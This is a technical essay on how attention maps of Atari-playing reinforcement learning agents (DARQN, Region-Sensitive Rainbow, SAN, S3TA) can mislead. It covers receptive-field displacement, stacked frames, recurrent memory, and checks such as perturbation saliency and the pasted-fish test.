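The grid is still 7 by 7, because the first layer's output width is now 20.5, which rounds down to 20. Every window moves one grey pixel up and to the left, and no window covers the last row and column of pixels. On a stretched map, the centres are off by 11 pixels at the left edge and 13 at the right, instead of 12 at both. The RLHive variant has a much larger effect, because its padding in the later layers removes most of the displacement.

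The attention layer, which Yang and colleagues call the region-sensitive module, works as follows. It first scales each cell's 64 channels so that the vector has length 1. Two small layers, which look at one cell at a time, then compute N scores per cell, giving N score maps A_n. The experiments used N = 2. A softmax turns each score map into weights P_n (in Space Invaders and Seaquest, a sigmoid does this cell by cell). Finally, the module multiplies the features I by each map of weights and adds the results:

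F = P_1 ⊗ I + P_2 ⊗ I = (P_1 + P_2) ⊗ I

The symbol ⊗ means that a cell's weight multiplies all of that cell's channels. The sum runs over the two maps, not over the grid, so F still has 49 cells with 64 channels each, and each feature's location remains available to the layers that choose the action. The weights are also easy to interpret, because every vector had length 1 before the scaling and its length afterwards equals its combined weight.

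Some caution about the two maps is warranted because, as the right-hand side of the equation shows, the later layers receive only the sum P_1 + P_2. A cell with weight 0.6 on the first map and 0.1 on the second gives those layers the same features as it would with the weights swapped. The maps can specialise in different objects, but the agent doesn't act on them separately.

After 50 million training steps, Region-Sensitive Rainbow beat the group's own rerun of Rainbow on four of six games. It scored 245,307 against 73,601 on Seaquest and 19,670 against 3,001 on Space Invaders. The Space Invaders gap is weaker evidence of an improvement than it seems, because the original Rainbow had reached 18,789 on that game with longer training. When Nikulin and colleagues later retrained both designs with another learning algorithm, neither was clearly better than the plain encoder on any of six games.

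### What the binary mask reveals

Yang and colleagues tried three ways of drawing the weights. They rejected the plain overlay because a cell's receptive field is not the grid square where its weight appears.

For the other two, they calculated the derivative of the highest score on each map A_n with respect to every input pixel. The absolute values, scaled to between 0 and 1, form a soft mask. Multiplying the frame by this mask keeps the pixels with large derivatives bright and darkens the rest, but the result looked fuzzy and rugged. So they turned the soft mask into a binary one, which keeps every pixel with a mask value above 0 and blacks out the rest. They found the binary mask clear and intuitive and used it for their analysis.

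The visualization is clear partly because it shows so little. The highest score is computed before the softmax, so it depends on only one of the 49 cells, and its derivative is zero outside that cell's 36 by 36 window. Inside the window, a derivative is exactly zero only if the rectifiers block every path from that pixel or the contributions cancel, which should be rare with 32 or 64 filters per layer. A threshold of 0 also makes weak and strong influences look the same. The visible region is therefore nearly the whole window, about 18 percent of the frame.

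Nikulin, Kosch and colleagues, who rebuilt the agent in 2019, also describe the mask as the receptive field of the neuron with the strongest activation. Saulières correctly describes it as a map of just the salient region, but a reader might not guess that the filter widths fix the region's size and shape. Apart from small gaps, each score map can produce only 49 different masks. The mask is the same whether the winning cell has 3 percent of the weight or 99 percent.

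The ball from the previous section makes the drawings easy to compare. Its centre is 21 grey pixels from the left and 42 from the top, and the cell in column 0, row 1 gets nearly all the weight.

| Drawing | Mark on the screen | Centre of the mark (from left, from top) | At the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain overlay | Block, 12 by 12 | 6, 18 | Dark |
| DARQN's reversed layers, with equal filter weights | Hill, 36 by 36 | 18, 26 | A quarter of the peak brightness |
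| Binary mask | Square, 36 by 36, one column of it off the screen | 17, 25 | Visible, like everything else in the square |

Only the binary mask plainly includes the ball, and it does so by including everything the ball could be confused with.

Yang and colleagues call the two masks the agent's gazes and use them to explain its strategy. In the racing game Enduro, the right gaze stays on the player's car and the road just ahead, while the left gaze usually shows other cars. When the agent has only 13 cars left to overtake, the left gaze moves to the counter at the bottom of the screen. Once the agent reaches its target, both gazes stay on the counter and the agent stops driving, since overtaking earns nothing more until the next day. At dawn, shortly before the new day's race, the left gaze shows the sky and mountains, and the agent starts driving again.

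This interpretation is plausible, but windows this large often contain an object by chance. A pixel near the middle of the screen lies in 16 to 25 of the 49 windows, so a window chosen at random would contain an object there about a third to half of the time. In Enduro, the player's car moves mostly sideways near the bottom of the screen, so even an attention window that hardly moved would often contain it.

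Ms. Pac-Man gives better evidence, because she crosses the whole maze and the right gaze follows her, while the left one shows ghosts, fruit or the last pellet. In Frostbite, the right gaze also follows the player, and the left one moves between ice blocks, the bear and the half-built igloo. A mask is unlikely to follow a moving figure by chance. But when the left gaze covers several objects, the mask can't show which of them mattered.

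Yang and colleagues admit that their visualization covers a large area and can't pinpoint single objects. They suggest combining grids of several resolutions, or using dilated convolutions, whose filters have gaps between their weights. The second option is risky because such gaps give DeepLab's receptive fields their checkerboard pattern.

### Penalising a diffuse map

The binary mask shows only one of the 49 cells the agent uses, so it leaves out most of what the agent acts on if the weight is spread widely. Nikulin, Kosch and colleagues, who took up this problem at AI Safety Camp in May 2019, pointed out that on such a coarse grid, even a small mask corresponds to practically all input pixels if it is diffuse, so the attention layer hardly restricts anything.

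In the standard encoder, the four corner cells of the grid together depend on 73 percent of the frame. The nine cells where rows 0, 3 and 6 meet columns 0, 3 and 6 together depend on the whole frame, but they would colour only 18 percent of the screen if the map were stretched to fit it.

Their remedy was to make spreading costly. The entropy of the attention weights p_i is

H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

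The entropy H is 0 when one cell has all the weight and highest when all cells have equal weight. For 49 cells and natural logarithms, the maximum is 3.89, and weight spread equally over nine cells gives 2.20. The team added λH to the training loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A large λ would keep the agent from relating distant objects to each other, so they tested several values on six Atari games. They trained the agents with the PPO algorithm instead of Rainbow because their software library had no full version of Rainbow.

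With λ = 0.0005, the penalty can never exceed 0.002, and it did not slow training. In five of the games, some value of λ visibly lowered the entropy without hurting the score. The exception was BeamRider, where no agent played well with or without the penalty. The team had expected this, because PPO starts to make progress on that game only after about 10 million frames, which is when training ended.

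So concentrating attention seems to have little downside, but the experiment didn't measure whether the attention is better placed. Entropy depends only on the sizes of the weights, not on where the cells are. Two neighbouring cells with half the weight each have the same entropy as two cells in opposite corners, but the neighbours depend on 22 percent of the frame and the corner cells on 37 percent. Even a single cell has a window 36 pixels wide.

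The penalty may make the highlighted spot sharper but move it away from the ball. If the agent spreads its weight evenly over all fifteen cells whose windows contain the ball, the stretched map shows a large blob centred 18 pixels from the left and 42 from the top, only 3 pixels from the ball. A strong penalty pushes the agent to concentrate its weight on one of the fifteen. If it chooses the cell in column 0 and row 1, the map shows a sharp spot that misses the ball completely.

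This matters less for the drawing method that Nikulin, Kosch and colleagues proposed, which doesn't stretch the map. The method uses a simple algorithm to find the peaks of the attention map. From each peak, it goes down to the convolutional layer below, picks the strongest activations connected to the peak, and repeats this until it reaches the screen. The result is a tree of features. The team displayed a tree with four branches for one frame of Breakout.

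Each step down the tree narrows the location. In the standard encoder, a cell in the final grid depends on a square 36 pixels wide, a cell in the second layer on one 20 pixels wide, and a cell in the first layer on one 8 pixels wide. Following a branch to the bottom therefore leads to an area covering less than 1 percent of the frame, compared with 18 percent for the binary mask. Unlike a heat map, the tree can also show which smaller features form a larger one, such as a ball near a paddle.

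The weak point is the rule for choosing branches. The strongest activation isn't necessarily the one that raised the attention score, since a wall or a scoreboard can activate the same filters in every frame. The team did not hide or move the features they found to see whether the agent's action changed.

They also compared the tree with gradient maps of the attention layer. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the input, and VarGrad takes their variance. Both looked sharper than the plain gradient at first, but much of the sharpness disappeared when they used more noisy copies. They concluded that much of the apparent structure had come from the noise.

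## The self-attending agent of 2019 and the effect of stacked frames

DARQN processes one image at a time, but Region-Sensitive Rainbow and most other Atari agents process a stack of four. Each weight on their attention maps therefore covers four moments, although researchers usually lay the map over a single image. In 2019, researchers who built a self-attending agent found a bright spot on its attention map over an empty part of the Ms. Pac-Man maze. They interpreted it as attention to an enemy that had been there a moment earlier.

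### Four images become one grid

Each filter in the standard encoder's first layer has 8 by 8 weights for each of the four images, or 256 in total. Its output at each stop is a sum over all four images:

u = Σ_t Σ_d w_t(d) I_t(d)

Here t indexes the four images and d indexes the 64 positions under the filter. Because u is a single number, each filter turns four images into one grid, and the later layers have no time axis.

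The first layer of a 2D convolutional network removes the time axis from stacked frames, but a cell's channels can still record when something was in its window, just as they can record fine positions. For example, a filter with weights of 1 for the newest image and −1 for the oldest responds where a bright object has just arrived, and a filter with the signs reversed responds where the object used to be. *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks* (2014) therefore overstates the loss when it describes temporal information as collapsing completely after this layer. The attention weight can't record timing, because it is one number that multiplies all the channels. If the window contains the ball in the oldest image and a paddle in the newest, the map doesn't show which of them produced the weight.

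Successive inputs also overlap. As *frame skipping and preprocessing for deep q networks on atari 2600 games* (2016) explains, the agent replaces only the oldest image at each step. Each image therefore stays in the input for four decisions.

### One input can contain eight screens

Each image in the stack is the pixel-wise maximum of two successive screens. Gymnasium, a software library for running Atari games and other test environments, uses the last two of every four screens, so the stack combines the newest screen and those from 1, 4, 5, 8, 9, 12 and 13 screens earlier. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) gives the same input as a formula, but mistakenly makes the three older pairs one screen too old.

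Taking the maximum keeps flickering objects visible, but it can produce a picture that never appeared on any screen. A bright ball that moves 2 pixels per screen appears in two places at once. A dark object on a bright background shrinks, because a pixel stays dark only if it is dark on both screens. If the object is 2 pixels wide and moves 2 pixels per screen, it disappears from the input.

Taking the maximum of two screens can create new shades of grey. The agent in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* takes the maximum of each red, green and blue value before converting the image to grey, with brightness 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B. If a pixel is pure red on one screen and pure blue on the next, its brightness on the two screens is 76 and 29 out of 255, but the maximum is magenta, with a brightness of 105.

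In one phase of training on Montezuma's Revenge, the same agent also receives a fifth image, which shows the moment of its last reward. If this agent had an attention layer, a bright spot in the attention map could correspond to something that left the screen long ago.

### A moving ball on a still image

Suppose a ball moves 2 screen pixels to the right per screen. The images are four screens apart, so the ball moves 8 screen pixels between images and 24 from the oldest to the newest. Shrinking the width from 160 to 84 turns these 24 pixels into 12.6 grey pixels, which is more than the 8-pixel spacing between neighbouring cells. The pixel-wise maximum adds about one more grey pixel.

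If the ball's centre is 46 grey pixels from the left edge in the newest image, it is at 41.8, 37.6 and 33.4 in the older ones. The standard encoder's columns of cells contain it as follows.

| Column | Window | Images with the ball in the window | Block on the stretched map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 36 | Oldest only | 0 to 12 |
| 1 | 8 to 44 | Three oldest | 12 to 24 |
| 2 | 16 to 52 | All four | 24 to 36 |
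| 3 | 24 to 60 | All four | 36 to 48 |
| 4 | 32 to 68 | All four | 48 to 60 |
| 5 | 40 to 76 | Two newest | 60 to 72 |
| 6 | 48 to 84 | None | 72 to 84 |

In the newest image alone, the ball lies in the windows of four columns. The older images add columns 0 and 1, whose windows no longer contain the ball.

If a cell in column 0 gets the weight, the stretched map shows a block centred 6 pixels from the left edge. On the newest image, this block is 40 grey pixels, or 76 screen columns, behind the ball. The ball's movement accounts for 12.6 of those 40 pixels, the old ball's offset from the centre of the window for 15.4, and the displacement of the block's centre for 12. Placing the centres correctly would remove only the last 12.

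### Self-attention and Grad-CAM

Manchin, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Attention that Works*, kept the stack of four images because they wanted the agent to relate different moments as well as different places. They added a self-attention layer between the first and second convolutional layers. Self-attention lets each cell collect features from all the others. In its general form, the layer calculates for cell i

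y_i = Σ_j a_ij g(x_j)

where x_j stands for the features of cell j, g is a learned transformation, and the weight a_ij depends on how well the features of cells i and j match. The main variant, the Self-Attending Network (SAN), adds y_i to the cell's own features x_i and passes on the sum.

The first layer's grid has 20 by 20 cells, so there are 160,000 weights a_ij, or 400 for each cell, rather than a single map. The layer also lets information from anywhere on the screen reach any cell, which removes the limit that windows normally set.

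Manchin and colleagues trained six variants and a baseline without self-attention on ten games, with three random seeds each, for 40 million steps. SAN beat the baseline in five games. It scored 315,727 against 222,650 in Demon Attack, 13,556 against 10,121 in Asterix and 4,217 against 3,342 in Ms. Pac-Man, but led by about 1 percent or less in Freeway and Krull. It trailed the baseline in Frostbite, with 1,481 against 2,503, and in Breakout, with 353 against 398. Manchin and colleagues report gains in 60 percent of the games, but they use the best of the six variants for each game, which favours self-attention.

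One variant had two self-attention layers that passed on only y_i, without the cell's own features. It did worse than the baseline in nine of the ten games and scored 148 in Breakout. A loss of information about which features belonged where might explain this, but a variant with one such layer still scored 376.

To see what the agents were using, the team did not draw the self-attention weights. They used Grad-CAM, which Saulières describes as a way to make saliency maps without changing or retraining the network. Grad-CAM starts from h, the score of the chosen action before the softmax, and calculates its derivative with respect to every value in the last convolutional grid. For each channel k, it averages these derivatives over the Z cells of the grid:

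α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂h/∂L_k(i, j)

It then adds up the channels L_k, weighted by α_k, and sets negative results to zero:

M(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k α_k L_k(i, j))

Manchin and colleagues enlarged M to the size of the input by bilinear interpolation and laid it over the newest frame. The pictures they call "attention" are therefore saliency maps, and they have the same displacement as any other enlarged 7 by 7 grid.

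Averaging the derivatives can also hide which enemy affected the action. Suppose one channel responds equally strongly to three enemies, but only the one next to Ms. Pac-Man affects the chosen action. If the derivative for this channel is 1 at that enemy's cell and 0 at the other 48, the average is 1/49. Grad-CAM applies this average to every cell, so all three enemies appear equally bright. This weakens the team's evidence that SAN agents track several enemies at once. However, the baseline's maps also come from Grad-CAM, so the method alone can't explain why the two agents' maps differ.

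### A bright spot with no enemy

In a series of four images from Ms. Pac-Man, an enemy near the bottom centre of the maze is visible only in the second and third. In the fourth, the attention map still has a bright spot where the enemy was. Manchin and colleagues concluded that the agent used the earlier images to compensate for the missing enemy. They called this the first visualisation of temporal attention in a reinforcement learning agent.

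The enemies do disappear from the input, which surprised the team because the preprocessing is meant to prevent it. The team describes the preprocessing code as choosing whichever of two screens holds more information, but the same kind of code in Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.atari_wrappers* takes the maximum of the two. An enemy therefore disappears only if it is missing from both screens, which would happen if the console drew it less often than every other screen. An enemy drawn on every third screen would be missing from every third image, and one drawn on every fourth screen would appear in all of the images or in none.

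The interpretation of the spot is less certain. A spot at the bottom of a stretched 7 by 7 map comes from cells whose windows cover the bottom 36 of the 84 rows, so another enemy higher up in those rows could have caused it. Self-attention could also have brought in features from a distant part of the maze.

Manchin and colleagues saw such spots only in agents with self-attention. This doesn't show whether old evidence or misplacement causes them, because the baseline gets the same stack of frames and has the same overlapping windows, so either could produce such spots there too. Self-attention may have led the agent to make more use of older images, or it may have moved features around the grid.

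The most direct test would be to erase the enemy from the two images that contain it and compute the map again. If the spot disappears, it came from the old images, and if it stays, something else caused it. Blurring the newest image at the spot would not help, because no change would be expected under either explanation.

Beylier and colleagues have most of the tools for a proper test. Their perturbation method blurs only the newest image, but their main method, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides an output among the pixels of all four images, so it could show how much each image contributed. They also read the positions of moving objects from the console's memory, which could locate an enemy on screens where the console did not draw it. Their dataset includes only inputs in which every object is present, so a test of flickering enemies would need new data.

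Another option is to control the flicker. *On Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (2017) describes versions of Atari games, introduced by Hausknecht and Stone, that black out entire screens at random. If the newest image is black, any spot that follows an object must come from older images. However, a black screen hides every object at once, so this test can't link a spot to one particular enemy.

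A simpler check is possible in Ms. Pac-Man, where Manchin and colleagues saw enemies disappear for eight frames before touching the player. Once an enemy has been missing from four images in a row, the stack contains no trace of it. If the spot disappears at exactly that point, this supports their interpretation, but if it keeps following the enemy, the stacked images can't be the reason.

### Is a trail an error?

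Pham and Cangelosi observed in 2025 that stacking four images leads to attention along an object's trajectory. Their extractor computes attention before any windows overlap, but its first layer still adds up the four images. So a trail can appear even without overlap, when each block on the map covers exactly the pixels behind it.

Pham and Cangelosi also built a version of the extractor for A3C-LSTM, which takes a single greyscale image as input and keeps its memory in an LSTM after the extractor. Its attention weights depend only on the current image, so stacking can't produce a trail. They report that the maps again highlight the important objects accurately, but they tried only a few games and did not measure the trails in either version. The two versions also differ in their learning algorithm and much of their network, so a visual comparison of their maps would not isolate the effect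 of stacking.

In the single-image version, however, the attention layer can't distinguish an approaching ball from a receding one if they look the same, because motion information only becomes available later, in the LSTM. The agent may still rely heavily on the past, but that reliance no longer appears on the map. Moving the memory into the encoder, as the 2019 agent S3TA does, lets past evidence influence the grid again. Outside Atari, Sharma, Dickerson and Tokekar (2022), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Security Games with Real-Time Information*, found by visual inspection that adding a convolutional LSTM made the attention maps of a simulated anti-poaching patroller more focused, although one input channel already recorded the patroller's own trail.

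A trail is misleading if the map is meant to show which parts of the current screen the agent is using, because it highlights places the object has already left. A viewer may then invent a reason for the agent to watch an empty spot.

But the old positions are also legitimate evidence, because they show the agent which way objects are moving, as *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) points out. Castro found that changing the number of stacked or skipped frames greatly affected DQN's scores, which suggests that agents do use the older images. When Nikulin and colleagues compared saliency maps with human eye movements, they counted the places people had looked at during all eight screens behind each input, so a map that highlights an old position can be correct by their standard.

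The second reading is more convincing, provided the trail comes from the old images. In that case the map describes the input correctly, and the mistake is overlaying it on only the newest image. Manchin and colleagues objected to maps on full-size colour screens because the agent never receives them. The same objection applies to their use of the newest image, which is only a quarter of what the agent receives.

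The ball's direction of movement can help distinguish a trail from displacement. If the ball passes the same point once from the left and once from the right, the trail changes sides, while the displacement of a given cell stays the same. A trail should also grow with the ball's speed and disappear when the ball stops.

Overlaying the attention map on a blend of all four stacked frames would at least show viewers where objects were in the earlier frames. It would not show which frame produced a cell's attention weight, but the derivative of the cell's attention score with respect to each frame's pixels could give an indication.

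## S3TA: a finer grid, a recurrent encoder and checks on the maps

S3TA (soft, spatial, sequential, top-down attention) is a 2019 DeepMind agent that receives one colour frame at a time. Its encoder keeps a memory of earlier frames, so information from those frames can reach its attention maps without a frame stack. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) trained it on 57 Atari games and then ran several checks on its maps. The grid has 540 cells instead of 49, and a stretched map probably shows them almost exactly where they belong. S3TA is therefore useful for studying what can still go wrong when displacement is nearly gone.

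### Keys, values and four queries

S3TA's two convolutional layers have the same filters and strides as the first two layers of the standard encoder, but they take the full 210 by 160 colour frame as input instead of a shrunken grey one. A convolutional LSTM replaces the third layer. *Convolutional LSTM Network* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2015) introduced this kind of layer to forecast rainfall from radar images. It keeps a memory vector for every cell of the grid, instead of one for the whole picture as an ordinary LSTM does. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Lovering, 2019) describes a reimplementation of S3TA that resets this memory to zero whenever an episode ends.

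The output is a grid of 27 rows and 20 columns with 128 channels per cell. Attention then works as follows:

1. The agent splits each cell's channels into a key of 8 numbers and a value of 120 numbers. It appends the same 64 numbers, which encode the cell's position, to both.
2. A separate, ordinary LSTM chooses the actions. A small network turns this LSTM's state from the previous time step into four queries of 72 numbers each.
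3. For query q and the key K_ij of the cell in row i and column j, the score is the inner product q · K_ij. A softmax over all 540 cells turns the scores into weights A_ij.
4. The agent multiplies each cell's value V_ij by its weight and adds up the results, which gives an answer a = Σ_ij A_ij V_ij of 184 numbers.
5. The four answers, the four queries, the last action and the last reward pass through two more layers into the LSTM that chooses the actions.

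Each of the four queries has its own attention map for every frame, and Mott and colleagues call each query-and-answer pair a head. The agent chooses its action from only the 736 numbers in the four answers, which is a severe bottleneck because the grid holds 69,120.

The second step is called "top-down" because the queries come from the agent's memory, not the current frame. The same frame can therefore produce different maps at different moments of a game.

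### A fixed code for position

Like DARQN, S3TA adds up the whole grid, which loses position unless the channels encode it. S3TA's 64 extra numbers, called the spatial basis, put it back. They are products of waves along the two axes, for example

S_ij = cos(πui/27) · cos(πvj/20)

where u and v set the number of half-waves down and across the grid. Four cosines and four sines per axis give 8 × 8 = 64 products. They never change during training.

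In the top row the vertical cosine is 1, so with v = 1 the number is 0.95 in column 2, 0 in column 10 and −0.95 in column 18. If a head puts all its weight on one cell, the answer contains that cell's code exactly. If it splits the weight evenly between columns 2 and 18, the v = 1 number averages 0, the same as for column 10. But with v = 2, the split gives 0.81 and column 10 gives −1, so the LSTM's input differs between the two cases. Positional detail finer than the cell spacing still has to come from the 120 learned channels.

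Because the keys also contain the position code, a query can select cells by content, position or both. If its 64 position numbers are zero, it gives high weights to cells that look a certain way, and the agent reads their location from the answer. If its 8 content numbers are zero, it selects a place, and the agent reads what is there. Mott and colleagues call the content numbers the "what" part of a query and the position numbers the "where" part.

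In the maps from Enduro, red marks where the content part of the score was larger, and blue marks where the position part was larger. One head scanned the horizon until a car appeared, then followed it, guided mostly by content. Another stayed on the road ahead of the player, guided mostly by position.

The colouring has a flaw, though, because adding the same constant to all the scores doesn't change the softmax output. If the content part contributes 5 in every cell and the position part varies between 0 and 2, position alone determines the map, but the colouring is solid red. Subtracting each part's average over the grid before comparing them would fix this.

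The position code can also create several bright spots without any object. A query that uses only the cosine product with u = v = 4 gives its highest score to two cells in the top row, ten columns apart. A trained query mixes many waves, so it is unlikely to produce such a clean pattern, but a viewer could easily mistake one for splitting.

### Scores

The bottleneck didn't make S3TA a weak player overall. The table gives scores over the 57 games, with random play at 0 and a human player at 100. Both baselines use a deeper encoder and no attention.

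| Agent | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline without memory | 284.5% | 1,479.5% |
| Baseline with an LSTM | 45.0% | 1,222.0% |
| S3TA | 407.1% | 1,649.0% |

Results vary widely between games. S3TA scored 12 percent on Chopper Command, where the baseline without memory scored 5,885 percent. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019) found this odd, since an agent with attention should be able to do at least as well by spreading its weight evenly. That argument isn't quite right, because even weights only give the average of the grid, while the baseline passes on the grid itself.

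Mott and colleagues also trained two versions whose attention doesn't depend on the action LSTM. One uses fixed learned queries, and the other weights each cell by the length of its key. On seven games the median was 541 percent for S3TA and about 275 percent for each alternative. The exception was Seaquest, where S3TA scored 28 percent and the fixed-query version scored 1,436 percent. S3TA had scored 547 percent on Seaquest in the main comparison, so a result from one game and one training run is weak evidence about the design.

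### Where the 540 cells look

Mott and colleagues give the filter sizes and the size of the grid but not the padding, which has to be inferred. Without padding, the two convolutions would produce a grid of 24 by 18 cells. With the usual "same" padding, which adds enough zeros at the edges that the output size depends only on the stride, the first produces 53 by 40 cells and the second 27 by 20. The 27 by 20 grid matches the published one, so the agent very probably pads its edges.

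The cells are 4 × 2 = 8 pixels apart. After the convolutions, each cell depends on 8 + 3 × 4 = 20 pixels along each axis. The convolutional LSTM applies a filter 3 cells wide to its input, which adds 2 × 8 pixels and widens the window to 36 pixels.

Horizontally, the window of cell j is centred at 8j + 4. Stretching 20 cells over 160 pixels gives blocks 8 pixels wide, also centred at 8j + 4, so the horizontal displacement is zero everywhere.

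The vertical fit is slightly worse because 210 isn't a multiple of 8. If the padding puts any extra row of zeros at the bottom, as is usual, the windows are centred at 8i + 3. The stretched blocks are 7.8 pixels high and centred at 7.8i + 3.9, so the true centre is 0.9 pixels above the drawn one in the top row and 4.9 pixels below it in the bottom row. Enlarging every cell to exactly 8 by 8 pixels and cropping the last six rows of pixels would reduce the error to 1 pixel in every row.

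In pixels of the original screen, S3TA compares with the standard encoder like this:

| | Standard encoder | S3TA |
|---|---|---|
| Block on the stretched map, columns by rows | 23 by 30 | 8 by 7.8 |
| Window of one cell, columns by rows | 69 by 90 | 36 by 36 |
| Largest displacement of a centre | 23 columns, 30 rows | 0 columns, 5 rows |
| Cells per axis that see a pixel in mid-screen | 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 |

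The last row is the same for both encoders because their windows overlap in the same proportion. A small ball in mid-screen can still influence 16 to 25 cells of S3TA's grid, and any of them might get the attention weight, but these cells lie much closer to the ball. In the worst case, when a pixel is at the rim of a window, the spot appears 18 columns or 22 rows away from it, compared with 57 columns or 75 rows in the standard encoder.

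Pham and Cangelosi later reported shifted and duplicated spots in S3TA's maps. Displaced centres can hardly explain them. The overlap could explain spots within those 18 to 22 pixels, but spots further away need another explanation.

The window size is uncertain because the main text of the paper mentions three convolutional layers before the recurrent one, while the appendix lists two. A third layer with a filter 3 cells wide and a stride of 1 would widen every window to 52 pixels without changing the grid or its centres.

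### Evidence that travels through the memory

The windows calculated so far cover only the current frame. A convolutional LSTM also reads its own previous state, and it reads that through a filter too. Its gates, which decide how much to store, erase and output, have the form

gate = σ(W_x * X_t + W_h * H_(t−1) + …)

where X_t is the new input, H_(t−1) the previous state, * a convolution and σ a function that squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. If the filter W_h is wider than one cell, a cell's new state depends on what its neighbours held a moment ago, and their states depended on their own neighbours before that. Shi and colleagues point out that the receptive field then grows with time, and that it stays constant if W_h is 1 by 1.

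Mott and colleagues list only one filter size, 3 by 3, for the layer. If it applies to both the input and recurrent filters, evidence can move one cell, or 8 pixels, in each direction per time step. A time step is four screens, or a fifteenth of a second.

| Age of the frame | Width of the region that can influence a cell |
|---|---|
| Current frame | 36 pixels |
| 1 step | 52 pixels |
| 4 steps (0.27 seconds) | 100 pixels |
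| 8 steps (0.53 seconds) | 164 pixels |
| 11 steps (0.73 seconds) | 212 pixels |

The screen is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, so after about 11 steps an event anywhere on it can affect the weight of a cell in the middle.

That is an upper limit, and the likely spread is much smaller. If the filter weights are equal, counting paths as for the standard encoder puts the evidence from 11 steps ago around the cell's centre with a standard deviation of only 23 pixels. The gates can also erase that evidence during those steps.

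However, training could produce a recurrent filter with most of its weight on the left-hand neighbour. This filter would carry a pattern steadily to the right at one cell per step, the speed of a ball that moves 2 pixels per screen. Shi and colleagues suggest that larger recurrent filters can capture faster motion, and they have some evidence that networks use this ability. They trained networks to predict ten frames of two handwritten digits bouncing around a square. A two-layer network with 5 by 5 recurrent filters had an error of 3,734, compared with 4,783 for one with 1 by 1 recurrent filters, larger input filters and slightly more parameters. Nobody has measured how far S3TA's filters carry evidence, and predicting frames rewards tracking more directly than playing Atari does.

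The encoder's memory weakens the link between a cell and a place in the image, and no way of drawing the map can fix this. A cell may be bright because of an object that was two cells to the left half a second ago. Moving the spot to the centre of the window won't reveal that, and using non-overlapping convolutions before the recurrent layer wouldn't prevent it.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, built related agents from stacked convolutional LSTMs, mainly for puzzles but also for five Atari games. To move information across the grid faster than the filters allow, they took the maximum and the average of each channel over the whole grid, transformed them and copied the result back into every cell. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a 2025 analysis of such an agent in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, describes this shortcut as a means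 of "quick communication across the receptive field". The analysis isn't about attention maps, and S3TA's published design doesn't include the shortcut, but in an attention agent that did, any cell could respond to any part of the screen after one pass through the recurrent layers.

### Three checks on the maps

Mott and colleagues compared the attention maps with perturbation saliency, the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues. They ran the trained agent for more than 200 normal frames, then made two saliency maps of the last frame, one for the action probabilities and one for the value, which is the agent's estimate of its future score. In Ms. Pac-Man, the blurs that changed the action probabilities were mostly right around the player and matched one of the attention heads. The blurs that changed the value were further along the paths through the maze and matched another head.

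This is good evidence about placement because the position of each blur is known. If the blur had the same shape as in the original method, it was about 12 pixels wide at half strength, or one and a half cells, so a shift of 30 pixels should have been visible. However, the comparison is by eye, and the published example comes from one game.

The saliency map also can't detect evidence from memory, because only the last frame is blurred and whatever the convolutional LSTM stored during the previous 200 frames stays intact. An object that the agent remembers well might get a lot of attention and hardly any saliency. Greydanus and colleagues probed the memory of their own agents by shrinking the LSTM's state by 1 percent and measuring the change in the action scores. The memory mattered most just before the ball reached the paddle in Pong and Breakout. Their LSTM had no spatial layout, so they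 could only shrink all of it at once. S3TA's encoder memory has a spatial layout, so shrinking it cell by cell would give a saliency map of the memory.

Mott and colleagues next tested whether the dim parts of a map matter. For each head, they set every weight below 10 percent of the largest to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1 again. The agent then played 15 times with the cut and 15 times without it.

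| Game | Score with the cut, relative to the score without it |
|---|---|
| Breakout | 88% ± 11% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 89% ± 13% |
| Seaquest | 116% ± 29% |
| Space Invaders | 98% ± 12% |

None of these differs clearly from 100 percent, although the data are also consistent with a loss of a fifth in Breakout. So the agent seems to rely on the bright cells, as the maps suggest.

The test is stricter for some heads than for others. If a head gives one cell a weight of 0.05 and spreads the other 0.95 evenly over the remaining 539 cells, the cut removes 95 percent of the weight. If all the weights are within a factor of ten of each other, it removes nothing. Mott and colleagues found both sharply peaked and diffuse heads in Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders. Even a perfect result would apply only to cells, because the cut leaves the contents of the bright cells untouched, and those contents may come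 from other parts of the screen or from earlier frames.

For the last check, they pasted a fish into the image of Seaquest. The fish came from the left at the start of an episode, which never happens in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it, fired and turned away. The fish existed only in the image, so the shot couldn't destroy it, and the agent turned back and fired again. One NeurIPS reviewer called this test "extremely convincing".

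The test shows convincingly that the pixels of the fish caused both the attention and the shots, so the agent wasn't just replaying a memorised routine. But an agent whose map showed the fish 20 pixels too far to the left would also have passed.

A small extension would measure placement directly. Moving the pasted fish one pixel at a time would show how far the spot lags behind the fish and where it jumps from one cell to the next. Removing the fish after a few frames would show how long the spot persists from memory alone and whether it drifts.

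### Static maps in a reimplementation

An independent attempt to rebuild the agent produced less encouraging maps. In *Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks*, George (2023) started from Lovering's code, switched to a deeper encoder and trained on four games. The agent mastered only Enduro, where the brightest regions of its attention maps hardly changed from frame to frame, whereas perturbation saliency for the same agent followed the approaching cars and the curve of the road.

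Poor play doesn't seem to explain the unresponsive maps. George also built a version that replaces the action LSTM with a transformer. It played all four games well, but its maps were still mostly unresponsive, apart from one head in Pong that brightened around the ball and some spots on the bricks, score and paddle in Breakout. This version also has no convolutional LSTM in its encoder, so the encoder's memory can't be a general explanation either.

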